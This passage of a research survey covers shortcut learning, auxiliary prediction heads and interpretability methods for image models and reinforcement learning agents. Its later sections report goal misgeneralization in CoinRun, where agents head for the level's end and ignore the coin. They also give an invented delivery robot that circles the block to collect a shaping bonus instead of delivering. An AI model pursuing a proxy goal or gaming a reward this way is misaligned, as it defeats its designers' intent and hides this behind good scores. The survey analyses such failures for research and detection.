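The comparison with standard training probably overstates the method's benefit. A standard network can use the shortcut, so it should do well when the correlation is unchanged, but even then it scored far below the weighted network. Its results also varied widely over the five runs. The improvement from 0.69 to 0.75 is better evidence that the penalty helps beyond the weights alone.

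Müller and Berens found that adding a distance correlation penalty to resampling barely helped on the reversed X-rays, but raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98 on eye scans with an artificial noise pattern. They also tried MMD, but used it to make the disease features resemble the sex features, while Makar and colleagues use it to compare the same features across two groups of patients. Two identical sets of features would perfectly satisfy Müller and Berens's MMD penalty. On the handwritten digits, combining their MMD penalty with resampling left line thickness readable from the digit features 98% of the time.

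Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, apply the same diagram to language models without retraining them. A second model rewrites the text so that only the shortcut changes, for example by swapping the pronouns in a biography. If the diagram holds and the language model has learned the training probabilities exactly, then

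logit M(x, s) = logit f*(x) + λ(s)

where the logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), M(x, s) is the model's prediction when the shortcut has the value s, and f* is the best predictor that ignores the shortcut. The term λ(s) is the logarithm of how much more common s is among positive training examples than among negative ones.

Suppose a model is trained to recognize surgeons from biographies, and 80% of the surgeons in the training data are men, compared with 20% of everyone else. If the rest of a biography makes surgeon and non-surgeon equally likely, the model predicts an 80% chance of surgeon with male pronouns and 20% with female ones. The difference measures how strongly the model uses gender, and averaging the two predictions removes the effect. If the rest of the biography makes surgeon 80% likely, the two predictions are 94% and 50%. Their average, 72%, is too low, but Matton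 and colleagues prove that such averages still rank the biographies correctly. In their tests on six language models, a version that chooses between equal and estimated weights often came close to retraining on balanced data.

### Finding the shortcuts among many labels

A hospital may have recorded dozens of variables without knowing which of them mark shortcuts. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally Motivated Multi-Shortcut Identification & Removal*, use extra predictions to find out. Their main medical example is diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that doctors diagnose from photographs of the eye. The procedure has three steps:

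1. Discard any label that is unrelated to the diagnosis once the other labels are known.
2. On half of the data, train a model to predict all the remaining labels from the image.
3. On the other half, check whether these predictions still vary with a label among patients who have the same diagnosis and the same values of the other labels. If they do, the label marks a shortcut.

The third step prevents an error that ordinary probes make. A photograph of the retina may predict kidney disease better than chance only because kidney disease often accompanies retinopathy. Among patients with equally severe retinopathy, the photograph should no longer predict kidney disease, so the test discards that label. The test keeps camera quality as a label because it affects the photograph directly.

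Zheng and Makar prove that the procedure finds the right labels, given enough data and several assumptions. The shortcuts must influence the image and be correlated with the disease but have no causal link to it. The image must not cause any of the recorded variables. Some model must also be able to predict each shortcut from the image perfectly, or, for yes-or-no labels, with fewer errors than there are patients in the rarest combination of labels.

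To test the procedure, the researchers pasted photographs of water birds and land birds onto water and land backgrounds and added black patches to imitate camera faults. Both the background and the patches were correlated with the type of bird. Ten other labels were related to the bird but had no direct effect on the image. The procedure picked out exactly the two real shortcuts in all ten simulations. When they applied the independence test to the raw images instead of the predictions, they found both shortcuts in only one simulation and one shortcut in the other nine.

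Narrowing the list also makes the weights more practical. Twelve yes-or-no labels and two types of bird give 8,192 combinations, most of which would have few or no examples in a dataset, while two labels give only eight. Networks trained with the selected labels did better than those trained with all twelve when the researchers reversed the correlations.

A second experiment, on retinopathy, had only one extra label, so it tested whether the method could remove a shortcut, not whether it could identify one. With the correlation reversed, the method's AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.69 for standard training. Zheng and Makar write that their approach "vastly outperforms others", but the gap is little more than the standard error of 0.026.

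This is the closest researchers have come to using extra predictions to detect shortcuts. The procedure finds shortcuts that are available in the images, but it never examines a diagnostic model, so a particular network might not use them. It could also miss shortcuts that matter. If a department uses only one scanner and no other department uses it, the department and scanner labels carry the same information. Each label then looks redundant once the other is known, and the first step discards both.

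This method also can't detect a shortcut that nobody recorded. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes a more visual audit. It maps how much each region of an image contributes to the shortcut and to the task, then groups images with similar maps. On five image datasets, some small groups contained a large share of a model's errors. A person still has to work out what the images in each group have in common.

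### Two targets with a hidden common cause

A second target can mislead a network if something unrecorded influences both targets. *Generative Multitask Learning Mitigates Target-Causing Confounding* (Makino, Geras and Cho, 2022) gives the example of photographs of people indoors, with hats and scarves as the two targets. The season affects both but has no direct effect on an indoor photograph. A network trained on winter photographs learns to treat a visible scarf as evidence of a hat, which becomes unreliable at other times of year.

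The diagram is the one that Makar and colleagues use, with the scarf in place of the scanner. Makino and colleagues make their correction when the network predicts, which avoids retraining. Instead of choosing the most likely value of each target separately, their rule chooses the pair (y, y′) with the highest value of

log p(y | x) + log p(y′ | x) − α log p(y, y′)

The last term lowers the score of pairs that were common in the training data. Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary rule, and setting α = 1 treats all pairs as equally likely beforehand.

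In an invented winter dataset, 40% of people wear both a hat and a scarf, 40% wear neither, 10% wear only a hat and 10% only a scarf. One photograph shows what looks like a scarf, with odds of 9 to 1 from the neck area alone. The head is blurred, and by itself it suggests no hat, by 2 to 1. A network that has learned the winter data perfectly gives a 59% chance of a hat and an 86% chance of a scarf, so it wrongly predicts a hat. With α = 1, the rule compares these ratios:

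| Pair | Product of the two predictions | Share of training data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat and scarf | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Hat only | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Scarf only | 0.35 | 0.10 | 3.54 |
| Neither | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The rule chooses a scarf and no hat, which matches the photograph. But it can overcorrect, because it multiplies the two predictions as if they were independent when each already reflects the other. If the odds of a hat from the blurred head had been 1.2 to 1, the rule would still have chosen no hat.

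Makino and colleagues tested the rule on photographs of clothing and of indoor scenes. The more they changed how often the targets occurred together, the more the rule improved accuracy. However, they chose the best α for each changed test set, which a developer could not do without knowing the new conditions. For practical use, they suggest the largest α that reduces accuracy on ordinary data by an acceptable amount.

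The example also shows that a second output may not be an independent check on the first. The hat and scarf outputs may agree because hats and scarves are worn in the same season, even if the hat output hasn't detected a hat.

### Extra targets and the worst-served group

Shortcut labels are expensive, so it would be useful if an extra target that doesn't need them could also improve results for the people or images on which a model does worst. Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, tested this with reconstruction, where a network fills in hidden parts of its own input. They measured worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut it gets wrong most often, such as water birds on land. They also tried an L1 penalty, which limits how much information the shared features can carry.

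| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, birds | Worst-group accuracy, toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Main target only | 80.1% | 51.6% |
| With reconstruction | 80.1% | 58.3% |
| With L1 penalty | 82.0% | 51.6% |
| With both | 83.3% | 53.7% |

Reconstruction alone made no difference for birds. It seemed to help for comments, but adding the penalty removed most of the gain. Standard deviations across runs were 3.4 to 6.6 percentage points, so none of these differences is reliable. Results were even worse without a pretrained network, with worst-group accuracy for birds at 4.5% with the main target only and 1.7% with reconstruction and the penalty.

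Kulkarni and colleagues explain the mechanism with artificial data that have one useful feature and one shortcut. After they add noise, the best weight for reconstructing a feature is

w = (σ² + μ²) / (σ² + μ² + σ²_noise)

where σ² is the feature's variance within a class and μ is the distance of the class averages from zero. With their values (μ = 1 and a noise variance of 1), the weight is 0.62 for the useful feature, whose variance is 0.6, and 0.52 for the shortcut, whose variance is 0.1. Reconstruction therefore favours the useful feature, but only because that feature varies more. If the shortcut varied more, the same extra target would favour the shortcut.

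The effect of adding reconstruction also depended on the capacity of the shared features. When capacity was tightly limited, adding reconstruction raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 94%. With a looser limit, the network could satisfy both objectives and still use the shortcut, and adding reconstruction lowered worst-group accuracy from 48% to zero.

A small set of shortcut labels helped more than the extra target. When the researchers used labelled validation data only to choose which version of the network to keep, training on the main target alone reached 85.4% for birds and 67.4% for comments, both higher than any figure in the table.

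### Removing one shortcut at a time

Real images often contain several shortcuts, and a developer may have labels for only one. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built a dataset to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each image shows an urban or a country car with a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. One method they tried, group distributionally robust optimization, uses shortcut labels to minimize the loss in the group where it is highest. The table compares its accuracy, calculated from the gaps they report, with that of standard training.

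| Shortcut labels used | Usual mix of images | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

With labels for the background only, the network did better with unusual backgrounds but much worse with unusual objects. The reverse happened with labels for the object only. All four methods that used one set of labels showed this pattern, and the gap for the unlabelled shortcut grew to between 1.2 and 3.9 times its original size. Developers who correct a reward model for one bias at a time similarly risk making another bias worse.

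Li and colleagues also found an unlabelled shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to every test picture, the accuracy of one widely used network fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

Their remedy trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image, plus an extra head that predicts which alteration is present and so sets the weight given to each layer. When they train the whole network, they prevent the extra head from changing the shared features, so that it can detect a shortcut without causing the final layers to use it. On the car images, the remedy kept accuracy within six percentage points of the usual level even when both background and object were unusual.

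Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect and corrects the impression that partial removal is pointless. In a simplified linear model, each cue has a strength. The network classifies an image correctly if the strength of the main cue, plus the strengths of the shortcuts that agree with it, exceeds the strengths of those that disagree. Suppose that the car has a strength of 2 and each shortcut a strength of 3. Training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds removes the background from the sum:

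| Unusual in the image | No shortcut removed | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 2 − 3 + 3 = 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Object | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 − 3 − 3 = −4 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |

A positive total means a correct answer. Removing the background makes the network fail on images with an unusual object, because the background had been cancelling out the object's influence. But the lowest total rises across the columns, from −4 to −1 to 2. Alavi proves that in this model, removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can harm particular groups. This fits the results of Li and colleagues, who found that accuracy on images where both cues were unusual rose in all eight of their experiments with one set of labels.

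Alavi found the same pattern in photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% after standard training, 93.4% after removing the background, 85.8% after removing the watermark and 98.2% after removing both. But removing only the background lowered accuracy on images with an unusual watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. The theory was less accurate when the main cue was weak. In a test with cats, dogs and four artificial shortcuts, accuracy fell by an average of 8.5 percentage points in groups that should have been unaffected.

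The method uses edits instead of shortcut labels, so it depends on the quality of those edits. On the car images, exact edits gave a worst-group accuracy of 94.1%, compared with 86.9% for the best method that used labels, but edits made by an image generator gave only 72.0%. Edits that accidentally change the main object are especially harmful while another shortcut remains. In the bird experiment with only the background removed, swapping the bird in 5% of the edited images cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

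Several shortcuts can also make one another harder for an auditor to detect. Alavi trained networks on images with eight shortcuts and changed one shortcut at a time. A single change rarely altered the network's decision because the other seven shortcuts outweighed it, so a test that counted changed decisions found no shortcuts in three of five runs. A test that measured how much the network's score changed found all eight.

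## Extra predictions in reinforcement learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a shortcut can affect a program's actions as well as its predictions. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its return is the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones counting less. The return is the main target, and many agents also have a value estimate that predicts it from the current situation.

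### What a sparse reward leaves out

A reward is sparse if most actions earn nothing, as when an agent gets a single point for leaving a maze. Training makes an action more likely if the return is higher than the value estimate, and less likely if it is lower. If the agent never finds the exit, its return is always zero. Its value estimate soon falls to zero too, leaving no difference to learn from. Even when the agent starts to succeed, training on reward shapes its features only to predict or raise the return.

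An extra prediction head gives the agent another error to learn from. The policy, the value estimate and the extra prediction are all computed from the same features, and each adds a term to the joint loss. The extra head's error adjusts the shared features but not the policy head. The agent never acts on the extra prediction, so a developer can delete the extra head after training without changing any action.

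*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, an early agent of this kind. It learned which actions would most change the pixels in each part of the screen, and it predicted from three recent frames whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. It also trained its value estimate again on stored experience. On 13 levels of a three-dimensional game, these tasks raised the average score from 54% to 87% of an expert human's, and the agent needed about a tenth as much experience to match the best score of the agent without them. Reconstructing the image sped up early learning but lowered the final score, perhaps because most of the image had nothing to do with reward.

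Extra targets can also preserve information that an agent's own reward might not. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, trained agents in team games to predict their teammates' movements and rewards. Performance improved by 16% on average over existing methods. But this improvement, like UNREAL's scores, gives little evidence of which of several possible reasons an agent acts on.

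### Explanations that changed what agents followed

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. Their agent moved around a small room with four objects and earned a point for walking onto the odd one out. In training, three objects had the same colour, shape and texture, and the fourth differed from them in all three features. An agent could therefore earn every point by using any one of these features alone.

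Some agents had an extra head that predicted sentences written by the program running the game. When the agent stood next to an object, the sentence described it. After the agent made a choice, the sentence explained the result, for example "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The researchers trained one group of agents without explanations and three groups with explanations that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. The rule for earning reward was the same in all four groups.

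The test separated the features by using four objects. One had a unique colour, one a unique shape and one a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique feature.

| Feature | Choices following it, without explanations | Choices following it, after explanations of that feature |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

Each group had only three training runs, but the differences between groups are far larger than the variation between runs. Because the test broke the link between the features, this is good evidence that an extra target can change which feature an agent uses, not only which features it encodes.

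The test with mismatched objects, not the extra head, showed which feature an agent followed. An agent trained on shape sentences had learned to mention only shapes, so it would have mentioned shape even for the one choice in eight that did not follow shape.

The extra head may have worked by making difficult features easier to use. In an ordinary version of the task, where only one feature at a time marked the odd one out, agents without explanations learned to use position and, to some extent, colour, but hardly learned shape or texture. They chose correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 91.3% for agents with explanations. Well before they mastered the task, the agents with explanations had learned to predict the sentences. But the sentence after a correct choice named a feature as the reason for success, and the experiment with matching features does not separate the effect of that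 hint from the effect of describing the objects.

The content of the explanations mattered, since random ones unrelated to the objects in the room did not help. Reconstructing the image without explanations did not enable agents to master the task. Giving the agent the explanations as inputs did not help either. Caruana and de Sa had similarly found that some features are more useful as outputs than as inputs.

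Explanations also helped agents find out by experimenting which feature was rewarded. In another task, the rewarded feature changed from episode to episode, and the agent could alter one object in each of three practice trials before a final choice. In the harder version, agents trained with explanations that named the rewarded feature succeeded 90.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for agents trained without explanations.

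### Why the extra labels have to differ

It may seem impossible for an extra target to separate features that always occur together. Lampinen and colleagues point out that only the uniqueness of the features always coincided. Their particular values did not, as in these invented training episodes:

| Odd one out | Other three objects | Unique colour? | Unique shape? | Colour word | Shape word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
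| Red triangle | Blue squares | Yes | Yes | Red | Triangle |
| Red circle | Green triangles | Yes | Yes | Red | Circle |
| Blue circle | Red squares | Yes | Yes | Blue | Circle |

A head trained on the question "Is this object's shape unique?" would receive exactly the same labels as one trained on the question about colour. But a head can't predict the shape word from colour alone, because red objects can be triangles or circles.

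In other training data, different targets even have the same values. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still crossed the level skilfully but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

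The agent's success rate can hide this failure even in the new levels. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in an agent's path. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

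Suppose a developer had added two heads to the CoinRun agent, one to predict whether it would reach the coin and one to predict whether it would reach the end of the level. Let cᵢ and eᵢ be the two labels for training episode i. Since the coin is always at the end, cᵢ = eᵢ in every episode, and for any head g reading any features hᵢ,

Σᵢ ℓ(g(hᵢ), cᵢ) = Σᵢ ℓ(g(hᵢ), eᵢ)

where ℓ is the prediction error. If the heads start with the same weights, they remain identical throughout training. Their labels also match whether the agent earns the reward, which the value estimate already has to predict. Splitting the reward itself into a part for the coin and a part for the end would not help, since both parts would always arrive together.

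Levels with the coin in the middle would separate the labels, because touching the coin ends the episode before the agent reaches the wall, while an agent that misses the coin and carries on reaches the end without it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

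Neither experiment needed an extra head, because moving the coin also separates the reward from the end of the level. An extra target is most useful when it varies in ways that the reward does not, as the shape words do. In CoinRun, a developer could give the coins different colours and train a head to predict them. The features would then have to encode something about the coin itself. These studies leave open whether the agent would then go to the coin.

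A little variation in training is not always enough to stop an agent from relying on location. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, placing it at random within a region in the upper right corner that they gradually enlarged. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

The value estimate is an extra prediction that many agents already make, and it partly exposed the fault in CoinRun. The researchers compared the agent's value estimates for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end, it kept moving right in all 114 cases, although its value estimate was highest just before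 the wall. The value estimate had correctly shown that the coin did not matter, but had wrongly suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

### When reward is enough to learn a hidden state

The CoinRun agent could see the coin, but in other tasks the agent has to infer an important hidden variable from what it has seen. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) examines when reward alone is enough for an agent to learn such a variable and when an extra prediction target helps.

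The tasks are finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read symbols. In one task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent chooses the symbol on about half the steps, and the symbol is random on the rest. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and earns a point only if the number of 1s is even at the end.

Allchin can calculate the best possible success rate because the rules are known. In the even-or-odd task, the agent can guarantee success if it controls the last step and has kept count. Otherwise its chance is 50%. It controls the last step half the time, so the best possible rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, which is 0.67 of the maximum. After training, a linear probe measures how well the agent's features encode the state. The same type of network learned the states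 perfectly when trained on the correct answers, so any failure came from training on reward, not from the network's size.

The training method made a large difference. Agents trained with a deliberately weak method played no better than chance on the even-or-odd task, and the probe found almost nothing. Five times as much training did not help. On another task, which required the agent to track divisibility by three, the extra training raised reward from 0.51 to 0.95 of the maximum and the probe's advantage over guessing the most common state from 2 to 34 percentage points.

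Allchin then used a stronger method, giving some agents an extra head that predicted the true state. The table covers tasks in which the symbols form a binary number and the agent succeeds if the number is divisible by a given divisor. The last column compares the probe's advantage over guessing with and without the extra head.

| Divisor | Reward without the extra head, as a share of the maximum | Change in reward with the extra head | Probe's advantage without the extra head, as a share of its advantage with it |
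|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 | 99% |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 | 52% |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 | 61% |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 55% |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 | 31% |

When the divisor was 2 or 3, reward alone was almost enough, and the extra head added little. With larger divisors, the agent had more states to tell apart, and the extra head helped much more. The trend was not smooth, and results varied widely between the five runs for some divisors.

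Allchin's explanation is that random symbols hide the effect of early actions. In the even-or-odd task, one random symbol makes both outcomes equally likely, whatever the agent did before. If the agent controls a fraction c of the steps and each random symbol shrinks the differences between states to a fraction σ of their size, the training signal for an action s steps before the end is at most proportional to

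(c + (1 − c)σ)ˢ

With c = 0.5 and σ = 0, as in the even-or-odd task, the bound is about 0.001 after ten steps. A head that predicts the state avoids this problem because it receives the correct answer at every step. The bound assumes that later actions do not depend on earlier symbols, so it describes an agent at the start of training better than a skilled one.

Developers seldom know the true state, so Allchin also tested a target that the agent can observe. At each step the agent saw an additional symbol, which revealed the state with some probability and was otherwise noise. An extra head predicted this symbol before it appeared. These are the results for divisibility by five:

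| Additional symbol | Extra head | Reward, as a share of the maximum | Probe's advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.50 | 17 points |
| Always noise | Yes | 0.50 | 14 points |
| Reveals the state 10% of the time | No | 0.90 | 38 points |
| Reveals the state 10% of the time | Yes | 0.93 | 47 points |

Predicting noise did not help, and most of the improvement came from seeing the informative symbols. A comparison without the third row would have overstated the benefit of the extra head. The head helped more on sequences longer than those in training, where it raised reward from 0.61 to 0.80. The first two rows average only three runs, and the baseline's 0.50 is well below the 0.72 in the earlier table, so small differences here mean little.

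### How often a good score hides a missing state

Allchin's experiments also give a rare estimate of how often agents score high without learning the right variable. Allchin generated 153 new automata and trained five agents on each. In 103 of them, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, so the effect of an early symbol never disappears from the state. Agents failed the probe test on 86 of these 103 automata and on 20 of the other 50.

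Only two of these 106 failures had a reward of at least 0.85 of the maximum, and the median reward was 0.48 of the maximum. So in these tasks, an agent that had not learned the state usually had a low score as well. The proportion of failures with high reward could be quite different in tasks where a shortcut exists, as in CoinRun.

Low reward alone did not show why agents had failed. On a task based on product barcodes, agents earned little reward and the probe detected almost no information about the state. On another task, where the sequence had to end in 1000, agents earned only 0.41 of the maximum reward even though the probe did 62 percentage points better than guessing. Adding the state as a prediction target addresses the barcode problem more directly, while the agents on the second task seem to need better training in how to act.

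Allchin also edited the agents' features along the probe's direction to test whether the agents used the states that the probe found. In seven policies trained with extra targets, the edit changed the preferred action to the one expected for the new state in 32% to 68% of cases. Random edits of the same size did so in at most 21%. For agents trained on reward alone for a similar task, in which sequences had to end in 101, editing the state had no more effect than a random edit in two of the five runs.

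In a smaller experiment with the language model Qwen2.5-3B, much of the information the probe found was already in the model before training, as with the race probes of Glocker and colleagues. On a short task with seven states, a probe could identify the state with 87% accuracy before any reinforcement learning, compared with 14% for guessing. In one run, the agent's reward later fell to 6% of the maximum, but the probe was still 78% accurate.

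### Training an agent to describe its situation

Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, return to sentences as targets, but theirs describe the agent's whole situation. Their agent moves around a grid, sees only a small area in front of it, and is not told its goal or the rules for combining objects. It earns a reward only if it reaches the goal. At every step, an extra head predicts five lines of text:

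- the agent's position and direction
- its goal
- its current subgoal
- its last action and whether this brought it closer to success
- the object it is carrying

The simulator supplies most of the correct answers, so nobody has to write them. The researchers compared agents with and without this head on 60 tasks, with ten training runs for each. Both kinds of agent solved the 15 easiest tasks. The extra head improved performance on all 15 tasks of medium difficulty, where the agent had to make an object and then reach or hold it. It helped on about 40% of the 15 hard tasks, and neither kind of agent solved the 15 hardest.

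The choice of target mattered here too. On two medium tasks that the researchers examined closely, predicting only the position and action worked well, but predicting only the goal and subgoal worked poorly. Nasir and colleagues suggest that knowing the destination is little use to an agent that doesn't know where it is. Another possible reason is that the goal stays the same throughout a task. If an agent trains on only one task, its prediction head can memorize the goal line, which then adds almost nothing to the shared features.

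Nasir and colleagues describe the text as a readable account of what the agent believes. They found that training with the full description made it easier to read from the features whether the target was visible and which subgoal came next. These results measure what the features encode, but the researchers did not change the encoded position or subgoal to see whether the agent would act differently. The text could therefore be accurate without explaining the agent's choices.

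The line about progress needs particular caution because, in the main version, its label comes from the agent's own value estimate. An action counts as bringing the agent "closer" if the estimate rises by more than a small threshold. An agent with the CoinRun fault would therefore learn to describe a step towards the wall as progress, even with the coin behind it. The researchers also tried labels based on the actual distance to the target. These worked about as well and would not repeat the agent's mistake if the developer had chosen the right target.

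## Splitting an agent's value estimate into named outcomes

An agent's value estimate is the sum of all the reward the agent expects, so a developer can see from it how much reward to expect but not where the reward will come from. In CoinRun, for instance, the estimate was highest near the end of each level, but a developer could not tell from the estimate alone what the agent would do there. Some researchers have tried to recover this detail by recording which situations an agent expects to reach, and others by keeping a separate total for each kind of reward.

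### Two futures with the same value

Many agents learn a value Q(s, a), the return they predict after taking action a in situation s. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) aim to explain an agent's choices by their intended outcomes, meaning what the agent is trying to achieve. They look for the future situations that contributed to an action's value rather than the calculations that produced it.

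Suppose a delivery robot has one parcel, which it can take to a house in the north or a house in the south. Either delivery earns 2 points, so both actions have a value of 2. Two robots with these same values may break the tie differently, so that one always goes north and the other always goes south.

Yau and colleagues use a slightly larger example to argue that nobody can recover intended outcomes after ordinary training:

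1. An agent starts in one state and can move to an upper or a lower one.
2. In each of these, one action earns 2 points and the other earns 1. Nothing else earns anything, and later rewards count in full.
3. Either route can earn 2 points, so after training both opening moves have a value of 2.
4. An agent that takes the upper route can therefore have the same values as an agent that takes the lower one.
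5. A method that sees only those values must give both agents the same explanation, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

The problem also arises without ties. An action with a value of 2 may lead to a certain reward of 2, or to an even chance of 4 or nothing.

Yau and colleagues conclude that no explanation of this kind is possible after training, but their example supports only a weaker claim. A developer who has the finished robot and a simulator can run it and watch it drive north. Yau and colleagues reply that a simulation shows what an agent does now, which can differ from what it learned to expect during training.

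Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, show how much a developer can still learn from a finished agent. Their method uses experience of the environment to predict what the agent's policy will bring about at each future step, and then splits the value by time:

Q(s, a) = Σₕ γʰ Oₕ(s, a)

Here Oₕ is the reward expected h steps later, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less. The method stops after H steps. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the part it leaves out is at most γᴴ/(1 − γ), or about 0.05 when γ is 0.9 and H is 50. Predicting only when rewards arrive would not distinguish the northern robot from the southern one, but the method can also predict events, such as arrival at the northern house.

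### Recording expected visits during training

To capture what the agent learned to expect, Yau and colleagues keep a second table while it trains. For each action in each situation, this "belief map" H holds the expected number of later visits to every combination of situation and action. Whenever the agent updates a value, the program updates the map in the same way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a)]

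H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of each update, r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and a\* is the action with the highest value there. The term 1(s, a) adds one visit to the current combination. Multiplying the expected visits by the reward R for each combination x should give back the value:

Q(s, a) = Σₓ H(s, a)[x] R(x)

The proof is by induction. Both tables start at zero, so the equation holds initially. If it holds before an update, multiplying the second rule by the rewards turns 1(s, a) into r and H(s′, a\*) into Q(s′, a\*). The result is the first rule, so the equation still holds afterwards.

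The delivery robot provides a check. Let it drive north, which earns nothing, and then hand over the parcel for 2 points. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the entries for driving north develop as follows:

| Trips completed | Value of driving north | Expected handovers in the north | Handovers × 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Many | 2 | 1 | 2 |

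A robot that drove south would learn the same values, but its map would show handovers in the south.

The quantity was already known. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses the same sum of expected visits and rewards, and traces expected visits of this kind to work from 1993. Yau and colleagues added the step-by-step match with the agent's values. The match requires that the reward depend only on the situation and action, and that both tables start at zero. Neural networks start from random numbers, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The map also comes from a separate network, which may make its own errors.

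In the experiments with tables, the values recalculated from the maps matched the agents' values. One blackjack agent had learned from a small, fixed set of past games. Its map showed that it overestimated how often it would go bust, which explained why it stopped drawing cards too early. A simulation would have shown the early stop but not the overestimate behind it. In a task where a taxi collects a passenger, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different routes of equal value, as in the proof. The maps from neural networks were noticeably fuzzier. None of these experiments tested whether the maps helped people understand an agent.

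Size is another obstacle. The taxi task has only 500 situations and six actions, but a complete map for it has 9 million entries. Yau and colleagues suggest predicting a short list of concepts instead, such as whether a chess piece will be pinned.

"Expected outcomes" would also be a more accurate term than "intended outcomes" for what the map records. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) cites a legal definition under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The robot's map includes every street on the way to the house, but passing through those streets is not the purpose of the trip.

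### Separate values for separate rewards

Designers often build a reward by adding several parts, such as points for a safe landing and a charge for fuel. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep these parts separate while the agent learns. For each component c, the agent learns its own value, and these values add up to the total:

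Q(s, a) = Σ꜀ Q꜀(s, a)

To explain why an agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, they subtract component by component:

Δ꜀ = Q꜀(s, a₁) − Q꜀(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for a₁ and a negative one is a reason against it. When there are many components, the method looks for the smallest set of reasons for a₁ that outweighs all the reasons against it. It then lists the fewest reasons against a₁ that make every reason in that set necessary.

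In this invented example, the delivery robot now has a full day's parcels. Its designer has added a small bonus, called a shaping reward, for every minute the robot spends near the next address, to help it learn to find the address. The robot has just arrived at a house and can either hand over the parcel or drive round the block again.

| Component | Drive round again | Hand over now | Difference |
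|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Deliveries | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Closeness to the address | 9 | 1 | +8 |
| Smooth driving | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Battery use | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | 34 | 30 | +4 |

The robot drives round again. The drawbacks, mainly fewer deliveries, add up to 6 points. The closeness bonus alone outweighs them, so it is the smallest sufficient explanation. The designer would reject this reason, because the robot is postponing deliveries to collect a bonus meant to encourage them. The designer couldn't see this from the totals of 34 and 30, which could be the same if a van were blocking the entrance.

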